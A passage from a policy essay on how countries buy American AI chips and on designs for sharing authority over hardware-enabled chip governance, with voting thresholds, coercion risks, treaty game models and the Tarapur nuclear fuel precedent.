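European purchases have gone almost entirely to American chips. JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, which Germany inaugurated in September 2025, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also agreed to align its security requirements with American ones to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". This is only a statement of intent, and the Commission cannot make companies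 buy the chips, but the EU would probably not have agreed to it if it planned to stop using American chips.

European sovereignty policy mostly concerns who owns the data centre and which courts can demand its data. These concerns are reasonable after the Microsoft and Anthropic cut-offs, but addressing them would not help much against a chip licence. A German company running an open-source model in a German data centre would still have to stop work if its American chips needed a licence renewal and did not get one. Europe designs some processors, but none that competes with Nvidia's for training large models, so for now its governments can reduce their dependence on American software much faster than on American chips.

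European governments have resisted more firmly when Washington has tried to control what they sell. Roll Call reports that the Dutch government objected, on behalf of ASML, to a bill that would put allied makers of chipmaking equipment under US export controls if their own governments did not adopt similar ones. In that dispute, the Netherlands has something Washington needs, which gives it leverage that it lacks as a buyer of AI chips.

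South Korea has been even less hesitant to buy American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 of its latest chips to the Korean government and to companies including Samsung and Hyundai. The government also supports domestic chip designers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which gives the country the beginnings of an alternative while it keeps buying from the US.

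### What the Gulf states, India and Malaysia accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted chips quickly and had ample money and electricity. The US government worried that China would end up with the chips or access to them. The terms the two Gulf states accepted are the clearest case of importers giving up some independence in exchange for computing power.

The main Emirati AI company, G42, had begun to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 Trump and the UAE announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the reported terms, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE promised to align its security rules with Washington's and to finance American data centres at least as large as its own.

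Chips arrived more slowly than the announcement suggested. It took until November 2025 for the Commerce Department to authorise G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approvals came with strict security and reporting requirements. Humain had said it would not buy from Huawei. The Gulf states accepted supervision of their data centres and limits on their other suppliers, but the terms did not include a device that would stop a chip if its licence expired.

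India accepted less than other importers did, though Washington also demanded less of it. It was in the framework's middle group, and its officials have long been wary of foreign control, as the story about GPS and the Kargil war suggests. The government's AI programme nevertheless assembled more than 38,000 processors by late 2025, most of them from Nvidia, and rents them to Indian researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. In a joint statement in February 2026, India and the United States said they would greatly increase their trade in GPUs and other data-centre equipment. Chinese chips are hardly an option for India, because the two countries' soldiers fought in 2020. India also wants to design its own GPU, but not until the end of the decade.

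Malaysia came closest to choosing Huawei. In May 2025 a deputy minister said the country would build a national AI system using Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 in place by 2026. The US government had just warned that using these chips could violate American export controls. The deputy minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. In July Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, as the US government had wanted. Malaysia evidently decided that a few thousand Huawei chips did not justify a dispute that might have endangered the much larger American data centres being built around Johor.

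### Whether governed chips would sell more widely

Supporters of governed chips think the technology could increase exports. A government that cannot see how a foreign customer uses its chips must either trust the customer or refuse the sale. If the chip could verify that it was still in Malaysia, or that it had not been added to a giant training cluster, the government could safely approve a sale it would otherwise refuse. Aarne, Fist and Withers made a similar argument in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act also want the Commerce Department to recommend ways to make export controls more flexible for chips with security mechanisms.

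The Gulf approvals partly support the first half of this argument. Washington had hesitated to let G42 and Humain buy chips, but approved the sales once the companies accepted security and reporting conditions. However, the promised investment in the United States and Trump's own interest in the deals may have mattered as much as the conditions. No one can say how many chips the same governments would have received without the conditions.

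In January 2026 Washington replaced near-certain refusal of H200 exports to China with individual review, under conditions that included independent testing in the United States and checks on the buyer. The United States had become more willing to sell, but China would not let most of the chips in. Verification can remove only the exporting government's objections, and it may add to the importing government's if it looks like a way to gain access to the chips.

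Industry groups argue that mandated controls would shrink exports. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Google, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose adding the chip-tracking bill to the defence act. The council claimed that "merely creating the impression" of deeper US government control is harmful, according to Roll Call. The H20 summons is decent evidence for this, because Chinese regulators cited a tracking requirement that Congress had not passed, and Nvidia says the chip had no tracking function.

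Outside China, there is little evidence so far for the industry's argument that the impression of American control drives many customers away. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in the year to October 2026, even though during that year a House committee unanimously approved the tracking bill and Washington cut foreigners off from two leading AI models.

The revenue figures are a weak test, however. Many of Nvidia's largest customers are American, including four of the five that Wraight lists as running its newest server racks. The fifth, Nebius, has its headquarters in Amsterdam. Demand has also exceeded supply, so if a customer left out of fear, another would take its place. Lost interest would reduce sales only once chips were easier to get. A location check is also much less intrusive than an operating licence, so customers who tolerate location checks could still refuse licences.

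Nvidia has also weakened the industry's case. It now requires neoclouds abroad to use its location software, the sort of measure that the industry's letter had described as a threat to trust. Nvidia presumably expects to keep most of these customers. If many of them move to other chips in 2027, that will be the first good evidence that tracking by itself reduces sales outside China.

Each side seems to be right about a different group of countries. Verifying how chips are used can widen access for a buyer that Washington partly trusts and that has no other supplier, such as the UAE. For a buyer like China, which has its own chipmakers and expects conflict with the United States, mandated controls are another reason to stop buying American chips. The industry's argument assumes that most importers are like China, but their purchases offer little evidence of this.

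### Who can afford to refuse

| Importer | Alternatives to American chips | Security ties to Washington | Urgency of demand | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Huawei and others, good enough for much inference | Rival | Very high | Beijing holds them down; companies want more |
| European Union | None yet for leading models | Most members are in NATO | Moderate | Intends to buy $40 billion of US chips |
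| South Korea | Domestic start-ups, still small | Treaty ally that hosts US troops | High | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips planned |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Chinese chips, which G42 and Humain have in effect given up | Close partners that buy US arms | Very high | Up to 35,000 leading chips each in the first approvals |
| India | None yet; Chinese chips politically difficult | Partner but not an ally | Growing | More than 38,000 processors, mostly Nvidia's |
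| Malaysia | Huawei, at the risk of US penalties | Loose | High, as a host for foreign data centres | Kept to American chips |

How urgently a buyer wants chips seems to affect the terms it will accept more than its choice of supplier. The Gulf states wanted very large numbers of chips within a year or two, and agreed to supervision, investments in the United States and limits on Huawei. India was in less of a hurry and conceded much less. China is an exception, because its companies want the chips as urgently as anyone but its government still refuses.

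Close security ties with the United States make dependence on American chips easier to accept, but they do not appear to be necessary. India is not a US ally and has been under American sanctions before, yet it still buys mostly from Nvidia. Security ties also do not prevent alarm, and Europe has complained more loudly than India, perhaps because Europeans had not expected to need protection from Washington.

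The purchases track the availability of an alternative most closely, as the model of buyer choice predicts. It is hard to be sure from this list, because China is both the only importer on it with large chipmakers of its own and the only US rival. Russia helps to separate these two factors because it is roughly a rival without good chips of its own. It has more reason than any other country to fear American control of its hardware, and Washington forbids the sales. But in 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped about 1,100 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, some with Nvidia's H100 chips, for $300 million in total.

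## Ways to share update authority and the leverage each leaves

A country that needs American chips could still bargain over who signs changes to the chips' rules. Aarne and Petrie examined several ways for states to share that authority, from a veto for every major power to updates that owners may refuse, but nobody has built any of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and put joint cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest class, "speculative", because it has no prototype. Ansari also expects many states to reject any system that concentrates the power to disable chips remotely, and found no detailed design for dividing that power.

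Each arrangement determines who can impose a rule, who can block one, and who can stop another country's chips by doing nothing. These powers depend heavily on whether one file renews every chip or each chip gets its own licence. An early memo on the design, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed renewing the rules by periodic broadcast, with no central register of chips. A signer that blocked such a broadcast would stop its own chips too, whereas with separate licences it could refuse one country without losing any of its own computing.

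### A veto for every approver

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, must all sign a rule change. If the approvers are the United States, China and the EU, each can block a rule but none can impose one alone. This protects all three from rules that serve one government's politics. But new rules can be no stricter than the approver least worried about AI risks will accept, and each additional approver makes agreement slower. Smaller states could act together as one more approver, but a small importer would have to win a vote inside its bloc before the bloc's veto could protect it.

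A state that had secretly escaped the rules on its own chips could also use its veto to block the update that fixed the flaw it had exploited, and so remain the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could lead major states to reject a shared ruleset.

If renewals also need every signature, any approver can stop the chips by doing nothing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats the prospects for enforcement as better when signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and each can halt development by withholding its key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states falling behind in AI could use such a veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. That would also be coercion, although the target would have accepted the risk when it joined.

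An approver might also fail to sign unintentionally, for example during a coup or a war, and Ansari lists unresponsive signatories as an unsolved problem. Lost keys are another danger. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes licensing circuits with the signers' public keys wired permanently into the chip. If someone destroyed all the matching private keys, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Where every state must sign, losing just one state's key would permanently disable the chips.

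### Voting by k of n

Under k-of-n voting, a chip accepts an update signed by at least k of n authorised signers. In Petrie and Aarne's sample program, the chip checks the signatures one by one, ignores duplicates and unknown signers, and accepts the update when it reaches the kth valid signature.

If some signers refuse, the update fails only when fewer than k are left. Blocking a change therefore takes

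n − k + 1

votes. Aarne and Petrie's text gives n − k, which is one too few, and the difference could cost a state its veto. Suppose the United States and China hold three votes each, the EU holds two and a bloc of smaller states holds one, and a change needs six of the nine. By the n − k formula, Washington's three votes would be enough to block a change. But the other members have six votes between them and could pass any rule over its objection. It would need a fourth vote to stop them.

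A winning coalition could write a rule that slows a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. Aarne and Petrie suggest it might do so over a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes, which would bring back the veto in practice. A state might still accept the risk of being outvoted if it could not tell whether it would usually be in the majority and wanted protection against any one country growing too powerful.

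The coalition could also use an update to change the list of signers. The six votes in the example could delete Washington's key and never have to outvote it again. A higher threshold for changing the list would help. Petrie and Aarne allow for different thresholds, so that changes to the whole system might need a supermajority while adjusting a number within a set range might need fewer signatures. Keys wired into the chip, as in Petrie's design, are safer still because no vote can remove them, but members also couldn't vote to replace a stolen key or admit a new member.

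Even when there are many signers, some may not be independent. Aarne and Petrie think that large multinational companies might bargain for votes of their own. The US government could pressure an American company that held a vote, or a foreign one that needed dollar clearing, as it did with SWIFT in 2018.

### Why easy renewal weakens new limits

Aarne and Petrie's remedy for deadlock is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules. If an extension needs signatures from m of the n approvers, the chips stop only when at least n − m + 1 approvers refuse. With three approvers, stopping the chips takes one refusal if all three must sign, two if two must sign, and three if one signature is enough.

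When two of three states must sign each renewal, any two can coerce the third by refusing to sign, because its own signature is not enough to renew its chips. Even if one file renews every chip, the two could sign an extension, install it in their own data centres and keep the file from the third state. A single leaked copy would end the blockade, since the same signatures are valid on every chip. If each licence worked only on particular chips, a leaked copy would not help the third state.

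When one signature is enough, no two key holders can block an update that a third is willing to sign. Petrie and colleagues describe the same arrangement for operating licences, in which a licence from any one of several governments is valid. A country's chips would stop only if all of those governments refused, so a country without a key would need only one of them to grant it a licence.

The drawback is that one signature can also keep old rules in force. Suppose all three approvers agree to halve the largest permitted training run. One of them signs the new rules, then secretly signs an extension of the old ones for a few of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist. If a licence from any one government is enough, a government could do this openly by issuing licences for chips that run the old firmware. It could also license smuggled chips, which would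 make licences much less useful to Washington for export control.

If renewal requires signatures from m of n approvers, any m of them can keep old rules in force, and any n − m + 1 can stop the chips by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so requiring one more signature means a secret extension needs one more participant and a blockade needs one fewer. With five approvers, requiring three signatures sets both numbers at three, and any other requirement raises one and lowers the other.

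Aarne and Petrie offer two ways to loosen this constraint. Chips with rollback protection could prove to other states which firmware they are running. A cheater could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre.

The more ambitious idea is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting updates. An approver that had signed the new rules could not then extend the old ones. This works best when rule changes must be unanimous, because every approver will have signed the new rules. Under k-of-n voting, a state that voted against the change could still sign an extension of the old rules, because it has signed nothing that conflicts with one. The details still need research.

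An importer without a key can be worse off with several signers than with one. Suppose three states each have a 30 per cent chance of refusing to renew the importer's licences in a crisis, and decide independently.

- If one of them holds the only key, the chance of a cut-off is 30 per cent.
- If any one signature is enough, it is about 3 per cent.
- If two signatures are necessary, it is about 22 per cent.
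- If all three are necessary, it is about 66 per cent.

Real governments do not decide independently. If two of the three are allies that always act together, the chance under the two-signature rule returns to 30 per cent, so the importer gains nothing from the extra signers.

Sharing keys helps most when a coercer needs unwilling partners. The country in the earlier example, with $2.1 billion at stake, would accept a demand of up to $840 million from a single key holder. If that key holder had only a one-in-four chance of getting enough other signers to refuse as well, whether or not the country complied, that limit would fall to $210 million.

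### Limits on the harm signers can do

A baseline ruleset limits how much harm a refusal can do. A ruleset that preserved half the value of a country's computing would halve the possible loss, and so halve the largest demand the country would accept. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND that preserves much less, cutting a chip with an expired licence to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

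Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular AI models as permanently safe, so that most chips used only for running finished models would never need a licence. This would suit a small importer, which mostly runs models that others have trained. But developers release new models every few months, and each would need its own signature. The signers could regain much of their leverage within a year or two by refusing to approve newer models. They would also have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because they could not withdraw an approval if a model later proved dangerous.

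Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would make k-of-n voting easier to accept, since a state that lost a vote could fall back on the baseline. They doubt that a major state would accept being excluded indefinitely from frontier research. One compromise is to give the approvers a veto over chips used for research and let chips used for everyday services run under the baseline.

In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the design, called for updates that irreversibly narrow the rules anyone can set later. For example, the signers could install an update that makes chips reject any future ruleset that caps training runs below a stated size. Each chip would then check a new ruleset's signatures and whether it respects that limit. The limit would bind a president more firmly than a predecessor's promise, because reversing it would require breaking into the chips.

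A minimum size is easy to state precisely, but fairness is much harder. Aarne and Petrie see no robust way to write a rule that bars future rules from favouring particular states. Limits on future rules also don't make signers renew the current ones, so a key holder could respect every limit and still let a country's chips expire. A buyer would therefore need a baseline as well.

Dalrymple thinks the power to change the list of signers could let one country's control become shared control without new hardware. A buyer would have to trust the first key holder to make that change. Dalrymple would also rule out any secret shutdown mechanism, which would give owners some protection against a surprise shutdown but none against a shutdown policy that the signers have published.

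His proposal for emergencies is more worrying for a possible target. He suggests that signers should be able to update the rules perhaps every ten minutes. If the rules also expired that quickly, a refusal to renew them would stop the chips almost at once, and the target would lose the months it could otherwise use to bargain.

Under a ratchet, owners may refuse any update, so the signers' only power is to withhold looser rules. Governments that wanted new limits would have to ask owners to prove which version they were running, and punish those who hadn't updated by other means. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could delay its own update until the others had installed theirs, and for a time be the only one able to break the new rules.

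An owner that refused to update its chips' original rules would keep its computing power but could still lose access to the best AI models. Newer chips could have a rule against sharing advanced models with any device that cannot prove it runs recent firmware.

### Leverage that shared keys do not remove

A vote on the rules for existing chips does not give a country the right to buy new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that TSMC's dominance in advanced packaging makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory onwards and, in the worst case, to halt production. A country with an equal vote on the rules for its current chips could therefore still lose most of its computing power over the few years that those chips last.

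The EU has already tried to get a promise about future supply. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington to sign and asked above all for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models. He came home without even an informal assurance. France had done better on exports. It lifted its objections to joining after the EU received informal guarantees that it would not have to copy American export controls, for instance on ASML's machines. Europe had much more leverage over its own exports to the alliance than over its access to American chips and models.

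Large data centres also need a steady supply of spare parts. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs in 54 days. If each faulty GPU had needed replacing, Meta would have replaced about 6 per cent of its GPUs a year at that rate. A government that blocked replacements could slowly reduce a data centre's capacity without changing its licences, as the United States did to Iran's F-14 fleet by withholding spare parts.

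Proprietary software is probably the most serious gap in any key-sharing scheme. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains between 10 and 40 small processors, some of which run a system with full access to the chip. Outsiders would need the manufacturer's help to reprogram these processors. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) warns that an attacker who could load different firmware could bypass a licensing scheme entirely.

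A vendor with sole control of the firmware key could let a favoured customer ignore an expired licence, or stop a chip whose licence was valid. Sharing the licence key would then achieve little unless the vendor's firmware updates needed signatures from the parties sharing that key. The other signers would also have to be able to read the code, which Nvidia has strong commercial reasons not to show them.

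A rival with a vote on updates could reject a bad patch, but it would still depend on the vendor for bug fixes because it would struggle to write a good patch for someone else's chip. The engineers who can write one quickly work for the vendor, and their government can stop them from helping. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American equipment makers began pulling staff out of a leading Chinese chipmaker within days. Petrie and Aarne observe that staff can also weaken the vendor's control, because a single rogue employee could leak firmware that helps an owner unlock tampered chips.

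Chips are also only one point at which a state can disrupt another country's use of AI. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes possible shutdowns at many levels, from hardware and electricity to networks and software, and notes that the party able to carry one out may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system. Washington did not need authority over chips to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June. A country that won a veto over chip licences would still be exposed to similar orders if it relied on American models or cloud services.

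### Open designs and parts from rival blocs

Shared keys are useful only if the chip actually enforces them. An open-source guarantee processor would let every state check the design, and Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security processors, as possible starting points. Publishing a design does not settle every doubt, because people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. A very suspicious state might therefore insist on a new design that rival states develop together, justifying each choice to one another.

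The finished chips must also match the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest picking about one device in 1,000 at random for detailed testing. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With 10,000 altered devices, the chance would be over 99.9 per cent, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Sampling should work better against sabotage on the scale needed to coerce a country than against the theft of an AI model, which might take only one altered device.

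Rivals who cannot agree on a common design could each supply a part. In one version, every device contains two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can then secretly relax the rules. But either could stop the other's chips by building a processor whose output later starts to differ, a sabotage risk that Petrie and Aarne acknowledge. If each device instead had three processors and followed the majority, a single saboteur could not lock it, but any two of the makers could still collude against the third, as in the voting schemes.

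In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the duplicate parts might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's price. The circuit that compares the outputs also needs an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps several nested ones from different makers. A country outside both blocs could rely on such a device as long as it believed the blocs would not collude.

Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be ones its rival cannot open. Aarne and Petrie advise against having each bloc make the other's guarantee processors, because the maker could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

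### How the arrangements look to different states

The table treats the United States as the dominant state and China as a rival with its own key. The small importer has no key. In every row except the last, chips expire unless they are renewed. The vendor keeps its separate powers over firmware and supply in every row.

| Arrangement | Dominant state | Rival with a key | Small importer |
|---|---|---|---|
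| One state signs everything (the rival has no key) | Can impose rules and stop any country's chips | Fully exposed, so likely to refuse the chips | Exposed to one state |
| All approvers sign changes and renewals | Can block rules and stop chips, but so can its rival | Has the same powers as the dominant state | Exposed to every approver |
| All approvers sign changes; a majority can renew | Keeps its veto but needs partners to stop chips | Keeps its veto but is exposed if the others unite | Exposed to any group large enough to block renewal |
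| k-of-n votes for changes and renewals | Can impose rules only with allies, and may lose votes | Exposed if the dominant state has enough allies | Depends on states whose votes decide the outcome |
| A licence from any one state is enough | Cannot stop chips alone or count on new limits being obeyed | Can keep its own chips running, including smuggled ones | Safe while one signer stays friendly |
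| Baseline ruleset after expiry | Can make only a weaker threat | Keeps basic computing but can lose frontier research | Keeps most everyday uses until it needs newer models |
| Irreversible limits on future rules | Gives up some powers for good, which makes its promises more believable | Protected from the abuses the limits describe, but not from a refusal to renew | Protected in the same way, if the signers choose limits that suit it |
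| Owners may refuse updates | Cannot tighten rules or stop chips | Can keep the original rules | Can keep the original rules, but may miss security fixes and newer models |

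## Whether update control deters international agreement

Almost every way of sharing update authority leaves someone able to restrict or stop another country's chips. A government invited to join an AI treaty therefore has to compare the risk that its partners will one day use this power against it with the risk that, without a treaty, its rivals will build something dangerous or gain a lead it can never close.

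When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the US vice president, whether America would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this an assurance dilemma, meaning the difficulty of knowing whether a treaty partner will keep its word. (Pauly uses the same term for a coercer's problem.) Chips that blocked prohibited computations in every country would largely address Vance's concern, but they would also give foreigners some control over American data centres. Ammann, who worked on the FlexHEG reports, and Hastings-Woodhouse count control by a single state among the serious pitfalls of such a system.

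### Treaties that verify and treaties that enforce

In a verification-based agreement, owners can use their chips to prove what they have done with them, but nothing stops an owner from breaking the rules. If a state cannot prove that it has complied, the others retaliate without using the chips, probably in part by dropping the limits themselves. Nuclear arms treaties have worked in much the same way. The United States and the Soviet Union could send inspectors to count each other's missiles but could not switch them off.

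In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules without the required signatures. The coercion problem arises almost entirely in agreements of this kind, because a chip that only produces proofs can run without anyone's permission.

Verification and enforcement both need special hardware. As Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, computations leave no physical trace on a chip, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched. The hardware for verification may be easier to build. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than make it impossible. That standard suits verification, because partners can respond to evidence of tampering, but it is too weak for enforcement. A chip meant to enforce a rule has failed once its owner gets inside,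 even if the tampering is visible.

States might accept chips that enforce rules, despite the greater risk, because the commitment lasts. Aarne and Petrie note that a state bound by a ruleset cannot abandon it overnight. A country with its own chip factories could start making ungoverned chips, but other states would have time to respond. This could matter most to a state that is militarily strong today but falling behind in AI. Without a lasting guarantee, it might be tempted to use its military advantage before losing it. Enforcement by the chips could also reduce the surveillance needed to track them, although inspectors would still have to check for tampering.

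The two kinds of agreement also fail differently. Under verification alone, every state keeps unrestricted chips and could use them for forbidden work the day the agreement ended, which might start a very fast race. Under a ruleset, a state that secretly defeated the controls on its own chips would gain an advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think verification is therefore more stable overall, provided it deals with the risks. The exception, they say, is a world in which a few hours of rule-breaking could bring decisive power, which they did not find plausible in April 2025.

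Rules are also hard to write because a computation's danger often depends on what someone later does with the result, which the chip cannot detect. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect chips to block a few kinds of training outright and developers to prove that they have safety-tested other powerful models.

### A model of when cooperation holds

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to work out when a state would keep to an agreement. There are two states or blocs, and each can comply or secretly cheat. Once one side discovers cheating, it leaves the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The model has four terms:

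- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, measured against U(C).
- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheats first wins the race.

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. Cooperation holds if cheating is worth less on average than complying:

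U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is then 1.35, so cooperation holds as long as P(W|D) is below 1 / 1.35, or 0.74. A state would cheat only if it saw roughly three-to-one odds of winning. If its partner would notice almost at once, the cheater gets little head start, and Aarne and Petrie put P(W|D) close to 0.5.

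They add that when P(doom) is high enough, cooperation holds however likely the cheater is to win. Their report gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which is a slip. For a cheater that is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1 and the condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. Cooperation is therefore stable whatever P(W|D) is when

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

With U(W) at 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent rather than 67. The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2, and above that the mistaken one makes cooperation look safer than it is. With U(W) at 4, it implies that an agreement is secure once the risk of catastrophe passes 25 per cent, when the correct threshold is 75.

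Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for U(W) as a compromise, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A state that valued land and resources strictly by quantity might set U(W) anywhere from 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would set it near 1. If U(W) is 4 and P(doom) is 0.1, the limit on P(W|D) falls to 0.28, so a state would do better to cheat even if its partner found out immediately.

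Their figure for P(doom) starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised it to 10 per cent because a race would presumably be more dangerous than the average future, and because the survey probably left out lesser disasters such as a war over AI. But the model depends on what governments believe, and they may be much less worried than researchers.

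Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also overstates the case for cooperation, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than lose a nuclear war. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the example would drop from 0.74 to 0.68.

It is harder to get a leading state to join an agreement than to keep it in one. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might still sign, given plausible values. With the values in their example, it would refuse, because racing would be worth 8 per cent more to it than cooperating. It would sign if it put P(doom) above about 17 per cent, or if the weaker side offered concessions that at least made up the difference.

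### An extension for the risk of coercion

In Aarne and Petrie's model, cooperation is worth 1 whoever signs the updates. The extension below is not part of their analysis. It subtracts the damage that a state expects from its partners' control over its chips. If *c* is the chance that they use this control against it, and *h* is the share of the value of cooperation that this would destroy, cooperation holds when

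U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1 − *c* × *h*

If there is a 20 per cent chance that coercion destroys half the value of cooperating, the right-hand side falls to 0.9, and the limit on P(W|D) in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.67. The table applies the same coercion risk to other values.

| U(W) | P(doom) | Limit without coercion risk | Limit with coercion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
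| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

For two great powers that both fear a catastrophe, a coercion risk of this size reduces the margin in favor of cooperating but doesn't eliminate it. In the main example, the expected loss from coercion would have to reach about a third of the value of cooperating before a state would gain by cheating even if it were detected immediately. In the third row, the coercion risk uses up all the remaining margin.

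Update control can also sustain an agreement, because partners can refuse to renew a cheater's licences. In the main example, the agreement holds only if a cheater's chance of winning is below 0.74 without update control, or below 0.67 with it. Without update control the chance is 0.75, so the agreement narrowly fails. If refusing to renew licences would cut the chance to 0.6, the agreement would hold. Partners could also refuse to renew the licences of any chips that a government claimed to have lost, so the government would gain little by hiding them in a secret data centre. These measures would not restrain a state that had already broken the controls on all its chips.

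As a rough guide, a state that expects coercion to reduce the value of cooperating by 10 per cent should prefer an enforcement agreement to a verification agreement only if enforcement would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least ten percentage points more. This assumes that cheating is equally tempting under both, which Aarne and Petrie doubt.

The extension treats the two sides alike, but a state that holds more of the keys faces less coercion and may benefit from it. It also treats *c* as fixed, although one episode of coercion would probably raise every member's estimate of it. It omits small states that are not signers.

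A state with little AI computing capacity has no chance of winning the AI race, and its refusal to join an agreement would not start one. If the United States and China restrained each other, it would be safer whether or not it joined. Joining would give it access to chips, but on terms it cannot vote on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 30 countries that host public cloud data centres with GPUs, and the other countries have very little to bargain with.

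Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless supports FlexHEG-style hardware, governed by an institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Gomes argues that poorer countries depend on models they can download and run themselves. Simply restricting those models would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, whereas governed chips might let the models circulate more safely. A country that would otherwise get nothing may find rules made by others acceptable, but it would still have good reason to ask what happens if the signers stop renewing.

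### Fuel for the Tarapur reactors

Importers of nuclear fuel have asked the same question for half a century. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and the machines that enrich it can also make material for bombs. Suppliers therefore want other countries to buy fuel from them instead of enriching uranium themselves, but a country that agrees depends on foreign deliveries for as long as its reactors run.

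General Electric built two reactors for India at Tarapur, which began operating in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States would supply the reactors' enriched uranium for 30 years, and India would use no other. Each shipment still needed an American export licence. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, made with plutonium from a different reactor. Four years later Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which stopped nuclear exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear plants to international inspection.

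India refused, and argued that an American law could not change an agreement made 15 years earlier. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two shipments. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate backed him by two votes. The dispute ended in 1982, when the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply.

The United States had a serious reason to interrupt India's reactor fuel supply, but the pressure failed. India never accepted inspection of all its plants, and it found another supplier. Its overall exposure was limited because most of its other reactors ran on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. The case is still worrying for a chip buyer because a later Congress overrode a 30-year promise, and the president who wanted to honour it barely managed to send one more round of fuel.

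Indian negotiators remembered Tarapur when they discussed civilian nuclear trade with the United States from 2005 to 2008. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to call together friendly suppliers such as France and Russia to restore them. In return for the whole deal, India put more of its civilian reactors under permanent inspection, but it did not give up enrichment. The assurances probably made inspections easier to accept, though India also gained access to a world market that had been closed to it.

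### The IAEA fuel bank

The IAEA's fuel bank offers a more general assurance. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that governments added $100 million. The agency's board approved the plan in 2010, and by the end of 2019 the bank in Kazakhstan held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. A member state can buy from it at market prices if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot find fuel elsewhere.

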